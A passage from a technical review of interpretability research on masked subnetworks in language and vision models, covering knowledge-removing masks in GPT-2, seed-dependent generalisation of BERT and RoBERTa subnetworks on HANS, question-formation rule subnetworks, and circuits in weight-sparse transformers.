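- On held-out stripes, a large fall is the purpose of the mask and shouldn't count as drift.
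- On images where the full filter gives zero, the subnetwork should normally give zero too. The sheep would show up here.
- On other images that activate the full filter, the right answer is less clear. A cat might excite the filter partly through the dog detector, so the researcher has to decide in advance what a dog subnetwork should do with cats.

An average difference can hide large changes on a few images. If the neuron's activation rose from 0 to 5 on one image in 100 and stayed the same on the rest, the average change would be only 0.05. The share of images whose activation changes by more than, say, half of a typical dog activation would show these cases, and the average signed difference would show whether activations had risen or fallen overall. The sample also has to be large. A researcher needs about 3,000 random images to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one with a change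 that affects one image in 1,000.

Measuring the drift would not reveal its cause. Anand and colleagues learned the mask instead of ranking parts as Hamblin and colleagues did, and they trained it to separate activations rather than preserve them. Their subnetworks are also smaller than the ones the scores could handle. Training a second mask to preserve the dog activations, while keeping the same fraction of parts, would isolate the effect of the loss. If both masks drifted equally, the small size or the training method would more likely be the cause.

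### Removing facts while preserving everything else

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (EMNLP 2024), looked for a small set of weights in GPT-2 whose removal would make the model lose particular facts without changing the rest of its behaviour. They made preserving that other behaviour part of the loss.

A fact here is a short sentence with its last word missing, such as "A car is a ___", where the answer is "vehicle". The facts come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense relations. Bayazit and colleagues drew ten target sets of 11 to 40 related facts, on topics such as locations, communication and fruit.

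The mask m marks the weights to remove, so the network under test is what remains, f(x; (1 − m) ⊙ θ). They masked only the upper half of the layers and used the same rounding trick as Yu and colleagues. The loss has four terms:

L = λ₁ · L_suppress + λ₂ · L_facts + λ₃ · L_text + λ₄ · L_size.

L_suppress applies to the target facts. It is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the remaining model's prediction. It pushes the model towards giving every word the same probability, without favouring any particular wrong answer.

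L_facts is computed on a control set of other facts (9,751 for WordNet and 5,455 for ConceptNet). It directly measures output faithfulness, as the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the remaining model's. This is stricter than checking only that the remaining model gives the correct answer. If the full model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the remaining model gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the first word is as likely as before, but the divergence is 0.07 instead of zero.

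L_text makes the same comparison on ordinary Wikipedia text from the WikiText-2 dataset. L_size, the average probability that a weight belongs to the removed set, keeps that set small. In the main experiments λ₁ was 1.5, λ₂ and λ₃ were 1, and λ₄ rose from 2 to 3 during the second half of training.

They measured the effect on the control facts and the prose using held-out examples. The unit is perplexity, which reflects how surprised the model is by the correct word. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gives the correct word a probability of about 1 in 100 on average, so higher is worse. These are the averages for GPT-2 small over the seven WordNet target sets:

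| Test | Full model | Change after removing the learned set | Change after removing random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts | 162.4 | +590.9 | +24.3 |
| Held-out control facts | 73.2 | −0.2 | +14.6 |
| Held-out prose | 37.7 | +0.5 | +2.2 |

The masks kept an average of 98.6 per cent of the maskable weights, a figure the paper calls "sparsity". They removed the other 1.4 per cent, roughly 600,000 weights in GPT-2 small, to target a dozen or so facts. Removing the same number of weights at random did far less damage to the target facts but more to the controls, so the choice of weights matters.

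For the larger models, Bayazit and colleagues report that perplexity on the target facts rose by an average of 253 per cent in GPT-2 medium, 5,589 per cent in GPT-2 large and about 730 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so the effect doesn't simply grow with model size. Most of the GPT-2 large average comes from one target set, whose two runs raised perplexity by 3,042 and 23,685 per cent. In GPT-2 medium, one run failed to suppress its target facts at all.

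GPT-2 small also recalled the facts poorly before removal. The correct WordNet answer ranked about 45th on average among all possible next words, and it fell to about 366th after removal. Complete suppression would give every word the same probability and a perplexity of around 50,000, but the average perplexity after removal was about 750.

The suppression extends to reworded sentences, but much more weakly. Bayazit and colleagues tested three target sets with 20 phrasings that they had not used in training. Perplexity on the target facts rose by between 492 and 916, and they conclude that the result carries over. But GPT-2 small was already poor at these phrasings, with an average perplexity of 3,231, so the rise is only about 15 to 28 per cent. With the original phrasing, perplexity on the same three sets at least doubled.

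### What preservation terms can and cannot protect

The best evidence that these terms work comes from leaving them out one at a time. These figures are changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small, averaged over three target sets and two runs each:

| Term left out | Target facts | Control facts | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Suppression | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Control facts | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
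| Prose | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the control facts, the search found a cruder solution that ruined the model's recall of facts in general. The prose term did nothing to prevent this. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, so checking that alone would have missed the damage. Each term mainly protects the kind of input it covers.

Anand and colleagues could have applied the same remedy to the dog filter by adding |z_sub − z_full| to the loss, computed over the dogs and a sample of ordinary photographs but not the stripes. In the invented example, one sheep in that sample would add 5 to the loss of the mask that keeps only F. This term would probably be harder to keep low than in GPT-2. Bayazit and colleagues leave more than 98 per cent of the maskable weights in place, so the remaining model starts out close to the full one. A subnetwork that keeps 3 to 7 per cent has much less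 left to reproduce the filter's other responses.

A preservation term also cannot protect facts that the control set omits. Bayazit and colleagues excluded every fact that shares a word with any of the target sets. This prevents the control set from working against the suppression, but it also leaves out the facts most closely related to the targets. If "A car is a vehicle" is a target, no control fact mentions cars, so testing on held-out control facts could not show whether the model had also forgotten that cars have wheels.

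One of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They split 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, into two halves. They removed the weights for the facts behind one half, trained only a new answer layer, and compared accuracy on both halves. With the mask for the first half, accuracy fell by 15.1 percentage points on the targeted questions and 7.0 on the others, where random removal lowered it by a similar 8.0. With the mask for the second half, it fell by 9.9 points on the targeted questions and 7.3 on the others, where random removal lowered it by only 2.3. The damage therefore stayed within the targeted questions in the first case but seems to have spread to the others in the second. Each half had only about 180 questions, so neither result is very secure.

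Averages can hide losses even within the control set. The WordNet results use 50 held-out control facts. If one of them became ten times less likely and the other 49 stayed the same, perplexity would rise from 73.2 to about 76.7. To choose which stage of training to report, Bayazit and colleagues first looked for one where control perplexity had risen by less than 5, so a loss like this would have met that criterion.

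Including a term in the loss also doesn't guarantee that the mask will satisfy it, because other terms can outweigh it. When Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of objective to mask whole neurons instead of single weights, perplexity on the WordNet control facts rose by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for random neurons. They suspect that the neurons their mask selected also carry other knowledge. If so, no mask over whole neurons could remove the target knowledge and preserve the rest.

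Finally, these terms compare outputs, so they don't directly constrain how the remaining model produces them. Bayazit and colleagues tested this indirectly by putting removed weights back at random, a few at a time. Perplexity on the control facts and the prose first rose and then fell, instead of moving steadily closer to the original model's. They conclude that the mask had been "slightly overfit for maintenance". Probably some of the removed weights had been cancelling each other out, like b and c in the first section, so restoring one without the other does harm.

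Three runs on the same target facts, differing only in their random seed, produced masks with only 3 to 4 per cent of their weights in common. Masks for three different target sets, found with the same seed, overlapped by about as much, though the shared seed may account for some of that. Removing all the weights chosen in any of the three runs with different seeds raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, about five times as much as a single mask did. It also raised perplexity on the control facts by 44.9, compared with 0.7 for a single mask, even though each mask had met the preservation terms on its own.

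## Subnetworks with equal accuracy that generalise differently

Bayazit and colleagues fitted three masks to the same facts, changing only the random seed. The masks had almost no weights in common, yet they served the same purpose. Subnetworks from masks that satisfy the same objective may still behave differently on shifted inputs. Two studies from 2024 measured this on language tasks where a shortcut and the correct rule agree on ordinary examples but not on specially written ones. In both studies, subnetworks that did equally well on the ordinary examples differed widely on the special ones, though the researchers explained this in different ways.

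### Sentence pairs where word overlap misleads

MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. It can do well with shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

HANS, a test from 2019, contains pairs on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. "The doctor advised the president" has the same words as "The president advised the doctor" but doesn't entail it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The actor ran" either. Bhaskar and colleagues focused on the four groups of 1,000 such pairs that BERT handles best. The right answer in these groups is always "no", so a model that relies on word overlap scores close to 0 per cent. The full model scored 83.3 per cent on MNLI, 86.7 per cent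 on pairs with swapped subject and object, and 33.0 per cent on the "if" pairs.

They then searched for masks over BERT's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, with the KL loss described earlier and mean ablation. Instead of fixing the penalty λ in advance, they set a target size. If t is the target share of parts to remove and s is the current share, they added

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

to the loss and kept adjusting λ₁ and λ₂ to push s towards t. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds for each target. No run removed an MLP layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads.

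With half the parts kept, all 12 subnetworks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on the "if" pairs ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 per cent. The test has 1,000 of these pairs, so chance in which pairs were sampled explains only a few points of that range. Some masks removed most of the full model's limited ability on these pairs, while the best subnetwork outscored the full model by 17 points.

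Which subnetwork generalised better depended on the type of pair. One subnetwork scored 41.4 per cent on the swapped pairs and 18.0 on the "if" pairs, while another scored 19.5 and 50.2. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that BERT handles word order better than conditionals, or the reverse.

Unlike the loss for the dog masks, this loss compared the subnetwork's predictions with the full model's, but the subnetworks still diverged from the full model. The comparison used ordinary sentence pairs, and the shortcut alone was probably enough for most of them.

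### Why the seed matters

There are about 10⁴² ways to keep 72 of 144 heads, so many different choices may fit MNLI equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. In the proof, the contributions of a network's parts add up, and with so many combinations, some must have nearly the same total. The totals needn't match exactly, because a small difference changes the answer only when the model's top answers have nearly equal scores.

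Suppose heads A, B, C and D contribute 3, 2, 4 and 1 towards "yes" on ordinary pairs, and the model answers "yes" when the total is above zero. Keeping only A and B gives 5, and so does keeping only C and D, so the ordinary pairs give no reason to prefer either mask. On a swapped pair, B's contribution changes to −9 and the others stay the same. The full total is now −1, so the full model correctly answers "no". A and B give −6 and also answer "no", but C and D still give 5 and wrongly answer "yes".

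*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Accuracy on a fitting set doesn't measure how close the model came to a different answer, so it is a poor guide to how many other masks would have performed equally well.

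The search may also have added some variation. For the half-size target, it gradually raised the share of the model to remove over 9,000 of its 9,300 steps, leaving only 300 at the final size. Bhaskar and colleagues found the results very sensitive to the learning rate. Some of the 12 masks might have changed further with a longer search.

### What changes with the fraction kept

With 30 per cent of the parts kept, nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every misleading group in HANS. But they did slightly better than the full model on HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer. A model that relies on word overlap would behave this way. These subnetworks still scored 74 to 76 per cent on MNLI. That was 7 to 9 points below the full model, so a researcher would have some warning that they differed from it, but much less warning with the half-size subnetworks.

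Accuracy on HANS fell fairly smoothly as the masks removed more parts. No subnetwork that kept less than 70 per cent of the parts generalised as well as the full model.

The variation between seeds also appears in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT that handles HANS much better. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of 12 subnetworks that each kept half the parts:

| Test | Full model | Lowest | Highest |
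|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| Swapped subject and object | 99.4 | 46.0 | 87.0 |
| Added prepositional phrase | 93.2 | 52.2 | 86.4 |
| Clause after "if" | 83.1 | 45.6 | 79.8 |
| Clause after a verb such as "believed" | 72.6 | 42.3 | 75.6 |

The range on MNLI is under 2 points, while the other ranges are all above 30. Even the best subnetwork lost 12 points on the swapped pairs, which the full model classified almost perfectly.

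GPT-2 behaved differently, in that its smaller subnetworks seem to have answered "no" more often whether or not it was right. On the "if" pairs, where the right answer is "no", the full model scored 47.4 per cent, while the subnetworks averaged 26.9 per cent with 60 per cent of the parts kept and 33.9 per cent with only 40 per cent kept. On two groups of pairs where the right answer is "yes", the smaller subnetworks' average accuracy fell, from 98.1 to 85.3 per cent on one and from 92.0 to 79.9 per cent on the other. If the test had contained only "no" pairs, the tendency to answer "no" would have looked like better understanding. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 also learns shortcuts for spotting contradictions.

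### Nine heads that every subnetwork kept

Research on grokking offers one possible explanation for these results. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, starts to generalise. On the competing-subnetworks account, the network contains a large subnetwork that memorises and a small one that generalises, and the small one eventually takes over. BERT seemed likely to fit this account because its accuracy on MNLI levelled off early in training and its accuracy on HANS rose much later.

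Nine heads appeared in all 24 BERT subnetworks, including those that failed on HANS. This counts against the account, under which subnetworks that generalise should use different heads from those that don't. If each mask had kept a random 30 per cent of the 144 heads, even 12 masks would have shared only about 0.00008 heads on average (144 × 0.3¹²). The same nine heads also appeared in masks fitted to a copy of BERT saved just before its HANS accuracy began to rise.

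Four of the nine heads mostly connect words that occur in both sentences. Others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine the heuristic core. They propose that BERT first learns simple comparisons between words and later adds heads that use the results to make finer distinctions.

To test this, they ablated core heads from the full model, leaving everything else in place. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

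| Heads ablated | MNLI | Swapped | Preposition | "If" | "Believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three early core heads together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

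The three early heads are head 0 in layer 4, head 5 in layer 2 and head 7 in layer 3. A subnetwork can contain all three and still fail on HANS, but the full model can't do well on the swapped pairs without them. This supports the idea that other heads build on their output. It also means that removing the core won't fix BERT's reliance on its shortcut.

Surprisingly, ablating these three heads made the model answer "yes" more often, to over 96 per cent of the swapped pairs. If the heads supplied the evidence of overlap behind that answer, ablating them should have made it less common. The shortcut must therefore have another source in the network, and these heads seem to matter more for correcting it. The heads in layers 8 and 10 seem more likely to drive the shortcut, because ablating either one lowers accuracy on MNLI and raises it on the "if" pairs.

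A small invented model reproduces the main pattern. Heads r₁ and r₂ each output 1 when the sentences contain the same words. Head k outputs the value of r₁ if the word order differs and 0 otherwise. The model answers "yes" when r₁ + r₂ − 3k is above zero.

| Heads kept | Same order (correct answer "yes") | Different order (correct answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| r₁, r₂ and k | 2, yes | −1, no |
| r₂ and k | 1, yes | 1, yes |
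| r₁ and k | 1, yes | −2, no |
| r₁ only | 1, yes | 1, yes |
| r₂ only | 1, yes | 1, yes |

Removing r₁ leaves every ordinary pair correct but disables the check on word order. A mask fitted to ordinary pairs would drop k, because k is always 0 on them.

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the damage in BERT as more than additive, meaning that ablating the three heads together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. This is true for the swapped pairs, where the separate losses add up to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1, but not for the "if" pairs, where the separate losses add up to 21.1 points and the joint loss is 12.9. The evidence that other heads depend on these three is therefore stronger for word order than for conditionals.

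The comparison with heads outside the core could also be fairer. All three heads are in layers 2 to 4, where a change can affect most of the later computation, but the comparison averages over heads outside the core without matching layers. Some of the damage may also come from spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense.

It is also unclear how specific the core is to word overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* later found that circuits made of whole components share many parts across examples of a task, but that ablating one task's circuit harms performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original task. A head may therefore appear in every mask because many tasks depend on it. In a second BERT model, trained to recognise questions that mean the same thing, eight heads appeared in all the subnetworks, and five of them also belonged to the MNLI core. Both tasks compare two sentences,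 so the shared heads don't show whether the core is specific to word overlap. The three early heads at least don't seem essential to everything, since ablating them together lowers the MNLI score by only 2.9 points.

### Does a network shrink when it starts to generalise?

Bhaskar and colleagues define a model's effective size on a dataset as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on that dataset comes within 3 points of the full model's. The competing-subnetworks account also predicts that effective size will fall as a model begins to generalise, as it does in grokking, because a small generalising subnetwork replaces a large memorising one. In BERT, however, effective size stayed roughly flat on MNLI and rose steeply on HANS as the model began to generalise.

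The rise in effective size is good evidence against a switch from a large subnetwork to a small one, but not against every kind of competition between subnetworks. Before BERT generalises, it gets most of the misleading pairs wrong, so a small subnetwork that uses the shortcut can match it by getting them wrong too. Once BERT gets many of them right, a subnetwork needs more heads to match it. Effective size would rise whether BERT had added heads to the small subnetwork or switched to a separate, larger one.

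Effective size also depends on how well the search works. Finding a subnetwork of a certain size shows that this size is sufficient, but failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove that none exists. Fitting a mask to HANS might have produced one.

### Two rules for forming a question

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) fits masks to examples on which a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. The main task is to turn an English statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. The shortcut is the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, whereas English follows the hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

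| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

They trained small transformers (six layers of eight heads each) from scratch on 50,000 questions that fit both rules and 50,000 statements to copy. The generalisation test has 10,000 statements like the second one in the table, and it checks only the first word of the model's question. Following the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent, following the linear rule scores 0, and guessing among the four auxiliaries scores 25.

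After the full 300,000 training steps, the models averaged roughly 75 per cent over five seeds. For the main masking experiment, Ahuja and colleagues used a model saved after 15,000 steps, when it scored 30 per cent. They fitted hard-concrete gates to its 48 heads, replaced the output of each masked head with zero, and computed the loss only on the first auxiliary of the question. The loss rewarded correct answers, not agreement with the full model. The result depended on the fitting set:

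| Fitting set | Objective | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | None | 30% |
| Original training data | Correct answers | 23% |
| 100 generalisation examples | Correct answers | 100% |
| Training data and 100 generalisation examples | Correct on the training data, wrong on the 100 | 0% |

The mask fitted to the training data removed about 80 per cent of the heads without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The 0 per cent subnetwork got every ordinary question right, so tests on those questions would not have distinguished it from a subnetwork that follows the hierarchical rule.

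The 100 per cent subnetwork did more than memorise its 100 examples, since its mask consists of only 48 yes-or-no choices and it also gets thousands of other test sentences right. The examples determined which behaviour the search looked for, but the weights had to be able to produce it.

Ahuja and colleagues describe the 0 per cent subnetwork as equivalent to the linear rule, but the score alone doesn't prove this. For the statement "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "doesn't", but a subnetwork that answered "do" or "don't" would also be wrong. Two of their other tasks provide better evidence. In one, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, so the only wrong answer is the one the linear rule gives. In the other, the model changes sentences from the past to the present tense, and they fitted the mask to sentences rewritten to follow the linear rule.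 They found subnetworks for both rules in both tasks.

They also repeated the search throughout training. A linear subnetwork first appeared after about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model scored only 5 per cent on the generalisation test. The search still found both for most of the remaining training, even as the full model moved closer to the hierarchical rule.

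### What the controls rule out

A mask that raises a model's accuracy from 30 to 100 per cent may have created the rule rather than revealed one the model had already learned. To test this, Ahuja and colleagues ran all three searches on networks with random weights. None of the resulting subnetworks did better than guessing, even on ordinary questions. Choosing among 48 heads is therefore not enough to create the rule in an untrained network. Masks over single weights allow far more combinations, so this result doesn't rule out the possibility that they create the rule.

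Random weights are also a weak control, because the trained network had already learned a lot about sentences. Its copying examples included statements like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The search might have combined several learned skills into a rule that the full model never used.

Comparing trained networks is a better way to address this. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the training data. The full model then generalised perfectly, and the search for a linear subnetwork failed. They tried 128 combinations of learning rate, penalty and number of steps, but the lowest score was 25 per cent, the same as guessing, against a target of 0. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, the search for a hierarchical subnetwork failed. It sometimes found masks with higher generalisation accuracy, but these did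 badly on ordinary questions.

The success of the original searches therefore depended on what the network had learned from ambiguous data. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the linear subnetwork never forms when some of the training data contradict it. The extra examples may instead have left parts of the linear rule in place but spread them over heads that the other rule also needs, in which case no mask over whole heads could separate the two rules.

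Models with a single head per layer are an exception in their results that makes this possibility worth taking seriously. These models averaged about 70 per cent on the generalisation test, compared with 60 per cent for models with four heads per layer, yet on average the searches failed to find a subnetwork for either rule in them. Their six heads allow only 64 masks, which may be too few to separate the rules. A network can evidently generalise fairly well even when no mask over its heads isolates a subnetwork that generalises.

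### What the 100 per cent subnetwork describes

The 100 per cent subnetwork poorly describes the full model's behaviour after 15,000 steps, because the two disagree on 70 per cent of the generalisation examples. The 0 per cent subnetwork might disagree on as few as 30 per cent, so the linear subnetwork could better predict the full model's answers at that stage.

It could still describe a mechanism that is present in the full model but has too little influence to determine the answer. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of competition. If subcircuits a and b make predictions Pₐ and P_b, the network's prediction is roughly

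P = w · Pₐ + (1 − w) · P_b,

where w is the weight on a. Let a follow the hierarchical rule and b the linear rule, with w = 0.3. For the walrus who doesn't sing, a gives "does" a probability of 0.90 and "doesn't" 0.05, while b gives them 0.05 and 0.90. The full model gives "does" about 0.31 and "doesn't" about 0.65, so it answers "doesn't". Removing b changes the answer to "does", although a itself hasn't changed.

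Ordinary language models seem to behave similarly. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how models for text and code complete sequences of closing brackets. Individual heads and neurons differ in how reliably they favour the right answer, and the models make mistakes when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. A model that often gets the task wrong can therefore still contain reliable components.

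However, we don't yet know whether the question-forming network works like this. The masked heads might have been supplying input to the remaining heads, so removing them could make the remaining heads compute something new. A researcher could test this by comparing the remaining heads' activations in the subnetwork and the full model on the same sentences. If the activations match, the mask probably uncovered an existing mechanism, but if they differ, it may have helped create one.

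The hierarchical subnetwork appeared before the full model began to generalise well, which offers some support for an existing mechanism. Another test would be to take the heads found at 9,000 steps and ablate them in the finished model. A large fall in generalisation accuracy would suggest that the full model had come to rely on them, though spoofing could also cause a fall. The masking experiments compare only outputs, so they can't distinguish these cases.

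### Rival subnetworks or a shared core

The two studies' findings conflict less than their explanations do. Bhaskar and colleagues counted the heads their subnetworks shared, but they selected those subnetworks for matching BERT's predictions, not for following a particular rule. Ahuja and colleagues looked for a subnetwork for each rule, but did not report how many heads the two share. In both studies the subnetworks also share every MLP layer, so none are completely separate.

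The invented model with r₁, r₂ and k shows how the same network could support both explanations. Keeping r₁ and k gives a subnetwork that handles word order. A mask fitted to ordinary pairs might keep only r₂. This subnetwork shares no heads with the first, so the two seem to compete. With another seed, the mask might keep only r₁, and the shortcut then looks like a core to which the generalising subnetwork adds k.

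The models and methods also differ. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was trained on MNLI, whereas the question-forming networks started from random weights. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that BERT's word-matching heads may have formed during pretraining. One study used mean ablation and the other zero ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a case in which zero and resample ablation give completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the choice of ablation method might affect which heads appear essential.

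Two experiments would make the studies easier to compare. The first would fit BERT masks to a small sample of HANS, including pairs where the right answer is "yes", and test them on the rest. If a small subnetwork did well, that would weaken the claim that BERT needs many extra heads to generalise. The second would count how many heads the linear and hierarchical subnetworks share, over many seeds, and ablate the shared heads from the full model. If this ruined performance under both rules, the question-forming network would also have a core of heads that both subnetworks depend on.

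*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) fitted circuits to different versions of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, using 600 prompts for each version and testing on 200 held-out ones. In 86 of 136 pairs of versions, one version's circuit worked on the other's inputs but not the reverse. A shortcut subnetwork nested inside a generalising one would produce this pattern, but as the paper points out, so could two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

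*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found more separation. It identified the neurons most sensitive to sentences built on hierarchical grammars and those most sensitive to sentences built on linear ones. Neurons for two hierarchical grammars overlapped significantly more than neurons for a hierarchical and a linear grammar. But each sentence in the study follows one kind of grammar, so the two sets of neurons need not produce competing answers to the same question.

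The clearest separation comes from a toy image task with coloured digits. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) froze a small network and retrained only its last layer, once to recognise the digit and once to recognise the colour. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three carried the digit and a different one carried the colour. Here, too, the method may have contributed to the result, because the retraining penalised the use of many neurons.

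### Training runs that commit to a rule

Competition between rules can also be seen without masks. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained question-forming networks with 50 random seeds and measured their generalisation accuracy every 2,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary questions was stable and the same for every seed. Generalisation accuracy was stable only in runs that ended at 100 or 0 per cent, where the network had settled on one of the rules. In the other runs it swung up and down during training.

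The questions in the training data fit both rules, but the sentences that the model copies largely determine which rule it learns. When the copying examples contained no statements with a clause inside the subject, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the copying examples were of this kind, most runs learned it.

These swings make the masking result harder to interpret. A model that scores 30 per cent after 15,000 steps may be moving towards the hierarchical rule, or it may be mid-swing. Ahuja and colleagues partly address this problem by finding both subnetworks throughout most of training. Qin and colleagues show that the rules compete to determine the output, but their measurements don't show whether the rules use separate heads.

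Which rule a model appears to follow also depends on the scoring method. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) retested a standard transformer on question formation. The transformer favoured the linear rule when the score covered the full question and the hierarchical rule on the paper's other measure. Ahuja and colleagues fitted and tested their masks on the first word alone, so a perfect score doesn't mean the subnetwork can write the rest of the question.

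### Larger and newer models

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and the question-forming networks have only about 18 million weights. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may generalise in a different way. The more recent studies discussed here examine related questions, but none repeats either masking experiment on a current large model.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested a newer language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, on HANS. It identified attention heads that help connect a word such as "what" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. Multiplying these heads' activations by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6. Heads that process sentence structure therefore have some influence on accuracy, but the gain of 2.6 points is small,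 and amplifying heads doesn't show whether they depend on a core that matches words.

A reproduction of a different experiment gives a more direct reason for caution about model size. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) re-examined how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. In GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, they confirmed the original finding that particular attention heads specialise in handling this conflict. The heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. The effect of ablating these heads also varied with the model's design, the wording of the prompt and the subject matter.

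## Circuits from weight-sparse language models on slightly different prompts

A mask over whole attention heads cannot separate two rules that share a head. Masks over single neurons are finer, but a neuron in an ordinary language model has hundreds or thousands of connections, so even a small circuit is hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore trained language models with very few connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI that was later a poster at ICML 2026. One of its circuits correctly predicted the full model's mistakes on new inputs. In February 2026 Jacob Drori repeated the approach on short English sentences, and many of his circuits failed when he changed one name.

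### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They lowered the share they kept from 100 per cent to its final level over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, that level was about 1 in 1,000. A neuron in such a model can take input from only a few places, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

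These zeros are part of the full model, and the mask is applied later, when the weights are frozen. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

### Pruning to a task

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. In one, a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same kind. In another, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs, and the two prompts in a pair differ only in the detail that determines the answer.

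The mask has one entry per node. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the running sum that all layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search works as follows:

1. Give each node a trainable score between −1 and 1, and keep the node if its score is positive.
2. Replace the activation of every other node with its average over the training text.
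3. Lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes kept, using the slope of a sigmoid in place of the jump.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15, which is what a circuit would score if it always gave the correct continuation a probability of 86 per cent.
5. Fit two more numbers, which rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs.

The loss rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the full model. Gao and colleagues added the last step because their circuits' probabilities were often badly calibrated, and they aren't sure it is justified in general. The two numbers fitted in that step are part of the result, like the bias that Andrade and Konkle refitted in AlexNet. The search is also sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues tuned them by running it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

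At any given task loss, the circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. The main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models because the same number of nodes has fewer connections when most weights are zero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared edge and node counts in an image transformer whose weights were pruned after training. The pruned model's circuits had far fewer edges than the dense model's but, at the same fidelity, slightly more nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points on a base of 15 per cent.

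Training a model with few weights may have a different effect from removing weights after training. Drori's post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* counts nodes and still finds smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

### Predicting the full model's mistakes

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When they ablated a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed. This shows that the circuits contribute to the task in the full model, as well as being able to do it in isolation.

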